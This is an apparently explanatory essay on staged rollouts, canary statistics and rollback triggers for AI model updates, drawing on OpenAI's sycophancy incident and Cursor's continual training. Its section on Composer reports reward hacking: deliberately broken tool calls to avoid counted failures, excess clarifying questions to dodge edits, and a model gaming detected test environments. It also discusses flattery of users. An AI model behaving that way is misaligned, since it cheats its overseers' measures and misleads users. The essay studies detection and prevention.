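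A worse score can also be a false alarm. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports a low score on a test for hateful content, which it traced to requests to translate hateful text. Its policies allow such translations. Software that acted on the score alone could have rolled back a harmless model. A company should therefore have people check a sample of the classifier's decisions, including decisions about the new version's outputs, before it lets the classifier start a rollback. After that check, a clear rise in dangerous medical advice or encouragement of self-harm justifies an automatic return to the old version. Sycophancy is more a matter of degree, so a rise should automatically pause the rollout while a person reads some of the conversations.

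#### Fixed test prompts

Engineers can give the old and new versions the same prompts, which makes it easy to attribute a difference in behaviour to the update. They can run these tests before any user is at risk and repeat them at every stage. A serious failure that reviewers have confirmed, such as giving instructions for self-harm, should stop the release or start a rollback.

Test prompts become less useful when nearly every version of a system passes them. For this reason, OpenAI's standard test for disallowed content was no longer useful for detecting small changes by the time of GPT-5, so OpenAI created a harder one from conversations that resemble real use.

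Choosing hard prompts can bias a comparison against the model used to find them. OpenAI built its tests for emotional reliance and mental health around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal answers. Suppose two equally good models each fail 10% of the time at random. If engineers keep only the prompts the old model failed, the new model will pass 90% of them and appear much better, but the old model would also pass 90% if they ran it again. Real failures are less random, but engineers should still collect new responses from both versions and include prompts chosen without reference to either version's performance.

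Length matters too, because OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become weaker in long conversations. A set of single questions would miss this.

#### Disagreement and user reports

With shadow traffic, the company can measure how often the new version gives a substantially different answer from the old one. A high rate does not show which version is right. Engineers should expect disagreement after an update meant to correct errors, and it may be a good sign when the right answers have changed. Disagreement is mainly useful for selecting conversations for a person to read, such as those in which the two versions give opposite advice about a medicine.

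User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. In March 2025, a month before the HH release, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the emails alerted the company to behaviour it had not seen before. At the time, its investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, not for signs of psychological distress.

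The number of reports is a poor guide to when to roll back, however, because some users campaign for a harmful version. Fortune (2026) describes how users revolted against OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-4o that February, partly because they found the newer model cold. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but this could mean about 100,000 people. A trigger based on the number of complaints might have brought back the more sycophantic model. Even a single credible report of serious harm should reach a person immediately. Complaints about tone can wait for someone to read a sample, even if there are a thousand of them.

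A company can cover all of this with eleven metrics, which is within Google's limit of a dozen. It could roll back automatically on failed requests, slow replies, forbidden tool calls, serious harmful advice and failures on fixed safety prompts. It could alert a person to changes in sycophancy, refusals, thumbs-down, dissatisfied follow-ups, disagreement and user reports.

### What OpenAI has measured since

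By August 2025, OpenAI had the measure of sycophancy that it had lacked in April. For GPT-5, it scored how sycophantic answers to realistic conversations were and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

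The A/B result matters most for staged rollout because it shows that a company can measure sycophancy in the traffic of a partial release, and that differences between versions can be large enough to see early. A measure like this might have caught HH. But OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to lower its sycophancy score, so the result would be more convincing if it came from a grader that was not used in training. If the same grader was used for both training and measurement, some of the improvement may come from GPT-5 avoiding whatever that grader labels as flattery.

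OpenAI has applied the check to at least one later personality change. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its developer forum, quotes an announcement that GPT-5 would become warmer and friendlier, with small touches such as "Good question". OpenAI said that internal tests found no more sycophancy than with the previous personality.

Emotional reliance is an attachment to a chatbot that comes at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of it. With the 800 million weekly users that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. In real traffic, an update to GPT-5 reduced answers that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines on emotional reliance by about 80%. OpenAI also added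 emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models.

OpenAI's automated tests and clinicians gave different estimates of how much an updated version of GPT-5 improved. On difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the automated score rose from 50% for the August version to 97% for the update, a 94% drop in failures. Clinicians found only 42% fewer undesired answers from the update than from GPT-4o. For psychosis, mania and similar problems, the automated tests showed 89% fewer failures, and the clinicians found 39% fewer undesired answers.

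The two comparisons use different older models, which makes the gap harder to explain. OpenAI had already reported that the first GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so the clinicians' baseline was probably the weaker model, and they might have been expected to see the larger improvement. Differences in the test conversations could account for some of the gap. Another possible reason is that OpenAI uses the same detailed guidelines to teach the model and to track its performance, so the automated tests may reward it for following them in ways that clinicians value less.

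OpenAI also warns that its measurements may change as its definitions and methods improve, so future figures may not be comparable with past ones. This is reasonable for research, but it makes a rollback trigger less reliable, because a new classifier that detects twice as many cases will double the measured rate without any change in the model. A company that improves its classifier should run the new version on both the canary and the control, and regrade a sample of older conversations to establish a new baseline.

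### Letting experts block a release

Expert impressions were the best warning OpenAI had in April 2025, but they are subjective and hard to turn into a rule. An engineer can't work out what to fix from "it feels off", and a tester may just dislike an unfamiliar style. If every uneasy tester can delay a release, updates will take longer, including those that make the model safer. Even trained experts disagree. The clinicians who graded answers for OpenAI agreed with one another in 71% to 77% of cases. If they rated half of all answers undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance alone.

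The April case may also make testers look more reliable than they are. People remember it because the testers were right. OpenAI has not published how many launches went fine after testers felt uneasy, so nobody outside the company can tell how often such warnings are false.

OpenAI replies that it will block launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. The programmer Simon Willison, in a commentary that shares the title of OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, also considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Their view is more convincing than the objection, because a metric can measure only what somebody has already thought of. In April, OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, so if it had waited for a metric to reveal the problem, the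 harm would already have happened.

The company can keep the delay short by turning testers' impressions into something others can check. Several testers could compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which, and note which answers trouble them and why. If more than one reports the same problem, the release waits a few days while engineers write prompts to test for it and search the canary's conversations for more examples. If HH had gone through this process, engineers could have followed up a tester's note that it praised bad ideas by writing fifty bad business plans and giving them to both HH and GG. They could have taken an afternoon to count how many plans each version praised, and kept the prompts for every later release.

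## Setting thresholds for automatic rollback

Ordinary variation in daily counts makes it hard to choose a rollback threshold. If an assistant refuses a harmless request in 2% of conversations, a canary with 10,000 conversations a day will average 200 such refusals, but the daily count will usually fall anywhere from about 173 to 227. A threshold of 210 would often trigger a rollback of a version that is no worse than the old one, while a threshold of 300 would usually miss a version that refuses harmless requests 40% more often.

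### Rolling back a good version or keeping a bad one

A trigger can roll back a good version or keep a bad one. With a fixed amount of data, a company can make one of these mistakes rarer only by making the other more common.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, measured how much caution reduced task completion by simulated robots over six rounds of upgrades. When each new skill replaced the old one immediately, the robots completed 72.9% of their tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With strict checks, they completed 67.4%, and no activation was unsafe. Real upgrades can fail in ways nobody thought to simulate, so a company should not expect strict checks to prevent every unsafe activation.

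The value of an alarm also depends on how many releases are bad. Suppose an alarm triggers a rollback for 90% of bad releases and 5% of good ones. If 10 of every 100 releases are bad, it rolls back, on average, 9 bad releases and 4.5 good ones. If only 2 are bad, it rolls back 1.8 bad releases and 4.9 good ones, so most of its rollbacks are mistakes.

A non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening a company will accept, expresses this choice as a number that managers can discuss before the rollout. A company might accept an increase in refusals of up to half a percentage point, or 5,000 more refusals a day in a service with a million daily conversations. In the same service, a margin of 0.001 percentage points (1 in 100,000) for serious harm allows up to ten more conversations involving serious harm each day, and managers may be less willing to approve the margin when it is stated as that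 count.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses such margins. A *deterioration test* assumes that the new version is no worse and stops the release only if the data show a decline. A *non-inferiority test* assumes that the new version is worse by the full margin and lets the release continue only if the data rule this out.

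Suppose refusals are 0.1 points higher in the canary, but the true rise could be as large as 0.7. The deterioration test finds no significant decline, so the release continues. The non-inferiority test can't rule out a rise of 0.5, so the release waits for more data. The non-inferiority test is therefore better for safety metrics, because a release can't pass just because its canary is too small to show a decline. Spotify uses both tests, and releases a change only if every protected metric passes its non-inferiority test and no metric shows a significant decline.

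### How many conversations a decision needs

Take a deterioration test that rolls back 5% of good versions and catches 90% of bad ones, with a canary and a control of equal size. Each group needs about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

conversations, where p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and 10% chances of error. For refusals that rise from 2.0% to 2.5%, this gives

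8.56 × (0.0196 + 0.0244) / 0.005² ≈ 15,000.

In a service with a million conversations a day, a 1% canary collects 10,000 a day. To detect a serious harm doubling from 1 to 2 in 100,000 conversations, the canary and the control group each need about 2.6 million conversations, so the canary would have to run for more than 250 days.

| Change to detect | Conversations per group | Time with a 1% canary | With 5% | With 25% |
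|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, 2.0% to 2.5% | 15,000 | 1.5 days | 7 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Refusals, 2.0% to 2.25% | 57,000 | 5.7 days | 27 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Severe risk of distorting reality, 0.076% to 0.152% | 34,000 | 3.4 days | 16 hours | 3 hours |
| Serious harm, 1 to 2 in 100,000 | 2.6 million | 257 days | 51 days | 10 days |

The third row starts from the rate that Sharma and colleagues measured in Claude conversations. The shortest times satisfy the formula, but a three-hour canary still misses most of the week. Halving the margin nearly quadruples the number of conversations required, so a company that insists on a very small margin needs a longer rollout.

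The chance of detecting an increase in a rare harm depends on the number of cases. In 2.6 million conversations, the old version would produce about 26 cases and the new one about 51. The 31-day schedule described earlier gives the new version 2.12 million conversations with randomly chosen users before full release. With an equally large control group, the company would have an 84% chance of detecting the doubling by then. The new version would have caused about 21 more cases than the old one would have.

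Shorter canaries have almost no chance of detecting the increase. The largest and longest canary that Commey recommends for prompt changes, 10% of traffic for 48 hours, would cover 200,000 conversations in this service. The company should expect two cases in the control and four in the canary, but a version no worse than the old one would produce four or more cases 14% of the time.

#### When nothing has gone wrong yet

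If the canary produces no cases of a harm in n conversations, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. This *rule of three* works because a harm with rate p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of not appearing in n conversations, and that probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

To show that a harm is rarer than 1 in 100,000, the company needs 300,000 conversations without a case, which takes 30 days with a 1% canary. Even a version with a true rate of 1 in a million has only a 74% chance of producing no cases in that many conversations.

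#### When one user has many conversations

The figures above assume that conversations are independent, but conversations by the same user may be correlated. For example, the assistant may refuse a chemistry student every evening because the student's questions look suspicious, and ten refusals to one student are weaker evidence than ten refusals to ten people. If each user has m conversations and any two of them have correlation r, the company needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many conversations. With m = 10 and r = 0.1, that is 1.9 times as many, or about 28,600 per group for the refusal example.

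Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, found that ignoring such correlations caused too many false alarms in data from Uber. Their remedy, a form of the *jackknife*, splits the users in each group into ten random parts and recalculates the metric ten times, leaving out a different part each time. The spread of the ten results shows how much the metric varies from user to user. The correction brought false alarms back below 5% with little loss of power to detect real changes.

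### Why frequent checks and many metrics cause false alarms

An ordinary statistical test has its stated error rate only if engineers run it once. If they check every hour and stop at the first bad result, each check adds another chance of a false alarm.

Repeatedly checking a canary with an ordinary statistical test can cause many false alarms. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated 100 canaries with no real difference between the groups. They ran tests with a 5% error rate after every new pair of observations, until each group had 5,000. One ordinary test raised false alarms in 64 of the canaries, and another did so in 57.

 

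Such false alarms also slow down releases, Lindon and colleagues point out, because developers search for faults that do not exist.

Long lists of metrics have a similar effect. With twelve independent tests at 5% each, the chance of at least one false alarm about a good version is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

The true figure is usually lower because real metrics overlap. For example, a user who gets a refusal may also press thumbs-down. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the error rate by the number of tests. With twelve metrics, the error rate for each test drops to 0.42%, and the refusal example needs about 27,000 conversations per group instead of 15,000. Testing fewer metrics reduces the number of conversations needed. If only five metrics can start a rollback, testing each at 1% keeps the total error rate below 5%. The company can tolerate more false alarms from metrics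 that only alert a person.

Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem. Every metric has to pass, so adding metrics makes a good version more likely to fail. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that if a good version has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it passes all ten less than 11% of the time. The solution is to collect enough data for a good version to pass each test almost every time.

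### How sequential tests work

A sequential test stays valid no matter how often engineers check the results. Lindon and colleagues built one for Netflix that takes five steps to compare all the values of a metric, such as the delay before a film starts.

1. For each group, the software draws a curve showing what share of the delays falls below each length.
2. It adds a band around each curve, wide enough to contain the true curve at every check with a chosen probability, such as 99%.
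3. If the bands separate in the bad direction at any point, it reports a regression, and the canary stops.
4. If the bands show that any worsening is smaller than a tolerance fixed in advance, it accepts the new version.
5. Otherwise, it waits for more data.

Bands that allow checking at any time have to be wider. With 10,000 observations and 95% confidence, a band for a single check extends 1.4 percentage points on either side of the curve, and the sequential band extends 2.8. In the simulation above, the sequential test raised no false alarms. It is cautious because its 5% limit on false alarms covers an unlimited number of checks.

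In one real canary, the test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds, and in another it detected a drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Comparing whole curves also reveals changes that an average hides, such as a few very long delays. An assistant's average sycophancy score could likewise stay the same while its worst answers became much worse.

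Netflix could get answers in seconds because it was measuring very common events that its software recorded immediately. An AI company should not expect the same speed. When outcomes arrive late, early results can favor the worse version. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) simulates a new version that looks better at first because its benefits arrive sooner, although the old version produces more benefit in the end. The paper's method reports what is known so far and leaves the decision to a person.

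#### Uber's hourly test

The test that Zhao and colleagues used at Uber compares averages or rates. At each check, the software calculates the difference between the groups and an interval around it:

difference ± √{ [V(V + τ)/τ] × [−2 ln α − ln(V/(V + τ))] }

Here V is the variance of the difference, α is the error rate, and τ is roughly the square of the change engineers expect. If the whole interval is on the bad side of zero, the rollout stops.

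Suppose the refusal rate is 2.0% in the control and 2.5% in the canary, and α is 5%. After 10,000 conversations per group, the interval for the difference is 0.5 ± 0.64 points, so the rollout continues. After 20,000, it is 0.5 ± 0.45 points, so the rollout stops. An ordinary 95% interval would have been 0.5 ± 0.41 points after 10,000, so an engineer using it would have stopped the rollout then.

By the paper's approximations, the test would need about 29,700 conversations per group to have a 90% chance of detecting this rise, but it would stop after about 13,700 on average. A comparable single test would need 18,500. Spotify's *What is Sequential Testing?* recommends another kind, the *group sequential test*, when a company can predict its traffic. Engineers plan a few checks in advance and divide the permitted error among them, which Spotify says adds only a few percent to the maximum sample.

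Zhao and colleagues tried their test on data from a real Uber rollout, with hourly checks and 200 simulated rollouts per setting. The test raised false alarms in 1% to 1.5% of rollouts without a change. When the researchers added an average change of 5% to the metric, the test detected it in 97% to 99% of rollouts, after 44 to 58 hours on average. The metric was normally 70%, so these results provide little evidence of how well the test would detect rare harms.

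Zhao and colleagues also compared three ways of deciding how fast to expand a rollout. A time-based schedule expands at fixed times unless an alarm goes off. A power-based schedule gives each stage enough users to detect a chosen change. A risk-based schedule estimates the possible damage and expands only while the chance of exceeding a set loss stays below a limit, such as 10%. The risk-based schedule detected problems soonest, but both it and the slower time-based schedule exceeded the loss limit in 12% of rollouts. They recommend starting with a time-based schedule because it is easier to understand and control.

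### How Google automates the verdict

Google's Canary Analysis Service was evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day by 2018. A separate tool installs the new version on part of a system, called the canary, then calls the service to compare it with a control running the old version, usually for at least five minutes. The service runs a statistical check on each metric. If any check fails, it returns "fail", and the tool can pause the rollout, roll back or alert a person. Google designed the service not to return a probability so that teams wouldn't have to invent their own rules for interpreting one.

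So many checks could raise constant false alarms, so the service also learns from earlier releases. It treats a failed check as normal and ignores it if that check has often failed in similar releases of the same program. This saves engineers from tuning every threshold, but an engineer who keeps retrying a dangerous release can eventually make its behaviour count as normal. An assistant that became slightly more flattering with every update could get past the checks in the same way.

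The service also makes only relative comparisons, such as whether errors have risen by more than 5%. These work badly when the normal value is zero, as it should be for an assistant's unauthorised payments. A company needs absolute limits for measures like this.

Davidovich and Chamley (2019), in *Canary analysis*, recommend testing the trigger itself before relying on it. Engineers can compare the current version with an identical copy, which should pass, and with a deliberately broken version, which should fail. For an AI assistant, they could create the broken version by adding an instruction to flatter users, then run it on replayed conversations, where it can't harm anyone. Davidovich and Chamley also suggest having a person confirm the trigger's results for a while. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) takes a similar experimental approach, treating the length of the comparison and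 the rollback margin as variables to test.

### When the classifier makes mistakes

The sample sizes above assume that the company can recognise every harmful conversation. In practice, it usually relies on a classifier. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of harmless ones (its specificity). If the true harm rate is p, the share of conversations it flags is

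0.90p + 0.01(1 − p).

When the true rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the flagged share rises only from 1.45% to 1.89%, because most flags are false positives. Detecting the doubling takes about 14,200 conversations per group, compared with 5,100 with a perfect classifier.

Detecting a harm that doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000 conversations with the same classifier would require about 2.1 billion conversations per group, because each 100,000 would produce about 1,000 false flags and one or two real ones. Collecting them would take more than eleven years, even if the company split all its million daily conversations equally between the versions.

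A second check helps a lot. If people or a much stronger model reviewed every flagged conversation without error, the company would need about 2.9 million conversations per group, of which reviewers would read about 29,000. That is still a lot of work, but feasible for a company.

The classifier's accuracy may also differ between the two versions. Suppose the new version's writing style lowers specificity from 99% to 98.5%. Even if the true harm rate stayed at 0.5%, the flagged share would rise to 1.94%, slightly higher than if the harm rate had doubled and specificity had stayed at 99%. Reviewers should therefore check samples from both versions, including conversations that the classifier did not flag.

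### Which decisions to automate

Automatic statistics work well for failed requests, slow replies, refusals and other behaviour that software can recognise reliably and that occurs in at least about 1 in 1,000 conversations. If any of these gets substantially worse, a canary can detect it within days.

One verified case of a forbidden action is enough to trigger a rollback, because the normal rate should be zero. The same rule would work poorly for a harm that already occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations. The 5% stage of the earlier schedule covers 350,000 conversations, so even a version no worse than the current one would have a 97% chance of producing at least one case.

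Targeted tests are suited to rare harms that the company can describe. Suppose engineers write prompts that provoke a certain kind of dangerous advice 5% of the time in the current version and 10% of the time in the new one. About 470 prompts per version are enough to detect that difference, compared with 2.6 million ordinary conversations to detect a doubling from 1 to 2 in 100,000. The tests cover only situations that engineers have thought of, so the company still has to investigate individual reports from real use.

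The response can also depend on how severe the violation is. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the worst violations stop a new version, while lesser ones can block its wider release or restrict it to a guarded configuration.

People have to judge behaviour that nobody has defined yet and harm that develops too slowly for a canary to detect, such as dependence on the assistant, and they need the power to act on that judgement. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires a canary to have criteria fixed in advance, an explicit stop condition and someone with the authority to stop it.

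## Releasing models that learn from their users

The sample sizes above assume that a version stays the same while engineers test it, but Composer, the model in the coding tool Cursor, can change every five hours. Cursor became Grok Build on November 30, 2026 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026), but its published accounts of Composer's training use the old name.

### How Composer learns

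Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a loop of five steps. RL is reinforcement learning.

1. Software in the user's editor records how people respond to Composer's work.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions with the current checkpoint and turns them into reward signals.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
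4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own CursorBench, which look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts again.

The loop takes about five hours. It can be this quick because most people react within an hour of seeing a suggested edit.

Cursor trains on real users because it finds them much harder to simulate than their computers. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, says that a model sometimes detects that it is in a fake environment and tries tricks to earn more reward. A test suite is also artificial, so good results in step 4 are weaker evidence than they seem.

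In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the loop increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13% and made responses 10.3% faster. These gains are modest and believable, but Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or margins of error, or list everything that goes into the reward. If the reward includes kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups, those two results mainly show that training improved the measures it was optimizing. Faster responses are welcome, but a model can also become faster by doing less work.

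Cursor first used the method on Tab, which suggests a programmer's next change and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) reports that each round for Tab took 1.5 to 2 hours. The retrained model showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

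### How Composer cheated

A reward hack is behaviour that earns reward without doing what the designers wanted. Jackson and colleagues describe two reward hacks that Composer learned from live use.

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the tool call was invalid. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could never count against it. As a rough model, suppose success earns +1 and failure −1. A task with a 20% chance of success is worth

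0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

on average, while a broken call is worth 0. Cheating therefore pays on any task that Composer expects to fail more than half the time. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered it, but a simple count of invalid calls would have been a good trigger.

The other hack was harder to recognise. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never discouraged asking too many, so Composer edited less and less. Cursor found this through monitoring and changed the reward. Each checkpoint may have asked only slightly more questions than the one before, so a long record, such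 as Cursor's chart of the share of responses containing edits, makes the trend easier to see.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but less likely to succeed, because people with work to do will object, and each hack then becomes a kind of bug report. The argument is good for faults that users notice, but they won't notice every fault. A programmer will probably complain about an assistant that keeps asking questions, but may keep code with a security hole in it without complaint, and the edit is then rewarded as a success.

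The argument that users will report a model's faults is weaker for assistants that people talk to about their lives, because users who like having their beliefs endorsed are unlikely to report it as a fault. User ratings helped make GPT-4o more flattering. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that when approval determines the reward, models learn to confuse comforting people with endorsing what they believe.

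### Other products that learn from use

Cursor does not appear to have published later results from the five-hour loop, and its more recent announcements emphasise other kinds of training. It trained Composer 2.5 (May 2026) on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and reports that this also led to unexpected reward hacking. In July, Cursor announced Grok 4.5, which it trained with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how programmers work with agents. A company can use such records to train a single new model and then release it in the ordinary stages.

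Cognition, which makes the coding tool Windsurf, also uses feedback from its product to revise its training runs, but its engineers decide what to change. When they realised that their agent had no efficient way to look up definitions and references, they built tools for this and retrained the agent. According to *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a blog post by the retailer Basenor, Elon Musk announced in February 2026 that Grok 4.2 would improve every week from real use. That could mean anything from continuous retraining to a weekly update based on complaints.

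The best-documented case outside language models is a system that Lyft introduced in 2021 to match drivers with passengers, which kept learning from the results. An ordinary A/B test would have been misleading, because a driver whom one version sends across town is no longer available to the other. Behdin and colleagues report that before the global rollout, Lyft ran extensive switchback experiments, in which a whole market alternates between the old system and the new one. Lyft was therefore testing a way of learning, including the changes it made along the way, rather than one fixed version. The new system brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue and reduced waiting times.

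A company with a conversational assistant could test its learning method in a similar way, but it would find the result harder to judge than Lyft did, since Lyft could count completed rides within the hour. Switching the same people back and forth would also make it harder to detect any effect that takes weeks to build up.

### Why slow tests and fast training conflict

Slow harms need weeks of observation, while Cursor's training works best on data from the newest checkpoint. The reason lies in the mathematics of policy gradients, the family of methods that Cursor used for Tab. Training estimates how to change the weights from

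average of R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s),

where R is the reward for action a in situation s, π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes that action, and ∇ gives the change in weights that would make it more likely. The average has to cover actions in the proportions in which the current model takes them. Data from an older model has the wrong proportions. If the old model took an action 1% of the time and the current one takes it 10% of the time, engineers can count each old example ten times, but then a few lucky examples can dominate the result.

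Jackson and colleagues add that training on older data increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A short delay is tolerable. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that letting simulated training run slightly out of date might lose a few percent but keep far more of the chips busy. However, the training steps he described take 5 to 15 minutes, so his estimate offers little reassurance to a company that wants to wait a month.

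A loop that releases a checkpoint every five hours produces 33 in a week and 268 in eight weeks. If users have become more dependent on the assistant after eight weeks, no single checkpoint is obviously the cause. A company has four main ways to deal with this.

| Option | What the company can find out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the canary while testing it | How one checkpoint affects people over days or weeks | The rest of the loop waits or moves on without it |
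| Treat each checkpoint as a release | Whether it crashes, breaks tools or greatly changes a common behaviour | Almost no evidence about small changes and slow harms |
| Learn in batches | How one batch affects users before the next begins | Slower improvement and older training data |
| Keep some users on a frozen reference | How far the model has moved in total, even over months | Those users miss improvements, and the cause of a change stays unclear |

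Freezing the canary gives the cleanest result, but if training continues during a one-week test, that result applies to a checkpoint that is 33 versions out of date by the end. The company could then release that checkpoint and lose a week of training, or release the latest one, which the test didn't cover.

Treating each checkpoint as a release can catch large, common faults. The service with a million conversations a day handles about 208,000 in the five hours between checkpoints. Detecting a rise in refusals from 2.0% to 2.5% needs about 15,000 conversations per group, so a canary with 7% of traffic and an equally large control would be enough. Detecting a rise to 2.1% needs about 344,000 per group, which is more than the whole service handles in that time.

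When a company updates a model in batches, it releases one version, collects data from it, trains the next version and tests that before releasing it. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey, distinguishes learning during a deployment from the analysis between deployments, when people can review the results and revise the learning method. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a research version of this process for language models, which collects users' interactions with one model, trains on what it extracts from them and deploys the updated model for the next round. Its account is optimistic, with better models producing better data for their successors, but that data can also carry bad behavior from one round to the next.

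Behdin and colleagues would object to a long wait. They argue that a deployed system should never stop learning while it still receives a useful reward, because the world is too complicated to master in advance and keeps changing as new software libraries appear, users change their habits, and the system's own actions affect what it sees next. They are probably right that freezing a model for good wastes information. But a model updated in weekly batches still learns, and their evidence comes mostly from the measures the systems were built to increase, such as accepted suggestions and completed rides, so it can't show whether something outside the reward got worse.

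A conversational assistant is better updated in weekly batches and checked against a frozen reference. Releasing every few hours makes more sense for a coding tool, which gets quick, fairly objective feedback, but its updates should still be checked against a frozen reference. If each checkpoint is compared only with the one before it, small losses can accumulate unnoticed.

### How small losses add up

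Suppose that a new checkpoint may complete up to 0.5 percentage points fewer tasks than the previous one. That sounds strict. But with 33 releases in a week, the rule permits a total fall of

33 × 0.5 = 16.5 points.

An assistant that completed 90% of its tasks on Monday could complete 73.5% a week later, having passed every test.

Most loops would do better than this, since training is supposed to improve the model. If each release moved the figure by 0.5 points in a random direction, gains and losses would partly cancel, and the typical total change after 33 releases would be about √33 × 0.5 ≈ 2.9 points. Small changes become dangerous when the reward keeps pushing the model in the same direction. Composer's added up because its incentive to avoid edits did not reverse between checkpoints.

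Gradual changes are much easier to detect by comparing each release with a frozen version than with the previous release, because the difference from the frozen version keeps growing. If each release raises the refusal rate by 0.01 percentage points, starting from 2%, a test of one release against the next would need about 34 million conversations per group to detect the change, which is impractical. If the company instead kept 1% of users on the frozen version and everyone else on the current one, it would have a 90% chance of detecting the rise in about a week.

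The rule for approving a checkpoint should therefore limit its distance from the frozen reference as well as from its predecessor. If no checkpoint may be more than 0.5 points worse than the reference, the total loss can't exceed 0.5 points, whether there are 33 releases or 3,300. The FDA similarly compares each update with the original device, though a device maker might update only a few times a year.

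A frozen reference can't be kept forever, because its knowledge goes out of date and the users who stay on it fall further behind. When the company replaces it, the new reference may already be slightly worse than the old one, and the decline can start again from there.

### Evidence-Governed Evolution

Subodh Lonkar, an independent researcher, offers the most complete answer to this problem in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*. The framework, Evidence-Governed Evolution, applies to systems that generate updates to their own prompts, memory, tools or weights. Whatever produces an update has no control over the tests used to decide whether to keep it.

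Testers first freeze the candidate version so that it can't change during the test. They then draw tasks that played no part in building it, run both the candidate and the version it would replace on those tasks, and compare the scores. If anyone uses the results to improve the candidate, those tasks have played a part in building it, and testers need new ones for the improved version.

The automated evaluator that gives the scores may itself be wrong. It might prefer the candidate's style, for instance, or the candidate may have learned to please it. Testers therefore take a separate sample and score it twice, once with the evaluator and once with a more trustworthy procedure, such as human graders who don't know which version they are reading. Lonkar uses the difference to correct the result:

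L = d − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − [w + √(8 ln(1/c) / m)]

Here d is the candidate's average advantage across n tasks, according to the evaluator, and w is how much the evaluator overstated that advantage on the m tasks scored twice. The square roots allow for chance, and e and c are the permitted probabilities of error. L is a cautious estimate of the real advantage.

Suppose the evaluator reports a gain of 15 points and exaggerated by 5 points in the double-scored sample. With 20,000 tasks in each sample and Lonkar's error limits for the first of a series of candidates, L is

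15 − 2.3 − (5 + 4.6) = 3.1 points.

To pass, a candidate must be better than the current version by a set amount on at least one main objective. On every protected ability, L must show that the candidate is no more than a set margin worse than a fixed reference. The candidate must also satisfy rules that no score can outweigh, such as limits on its permissions. It goes to a canary only after meeting all these conditions, and it stays frozen there.

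When the company wants a new reference, it runs a *bridge test* comparing the new one with the old, on fresh tasks and with its own margin. The margins add up. If candidates may be 0.5 points worse than the current reference, and each bridge test allows another 0.5, then after twelve monthly replacements the system can be at most

0.5 + 12 × 0.5 = 6.5 points

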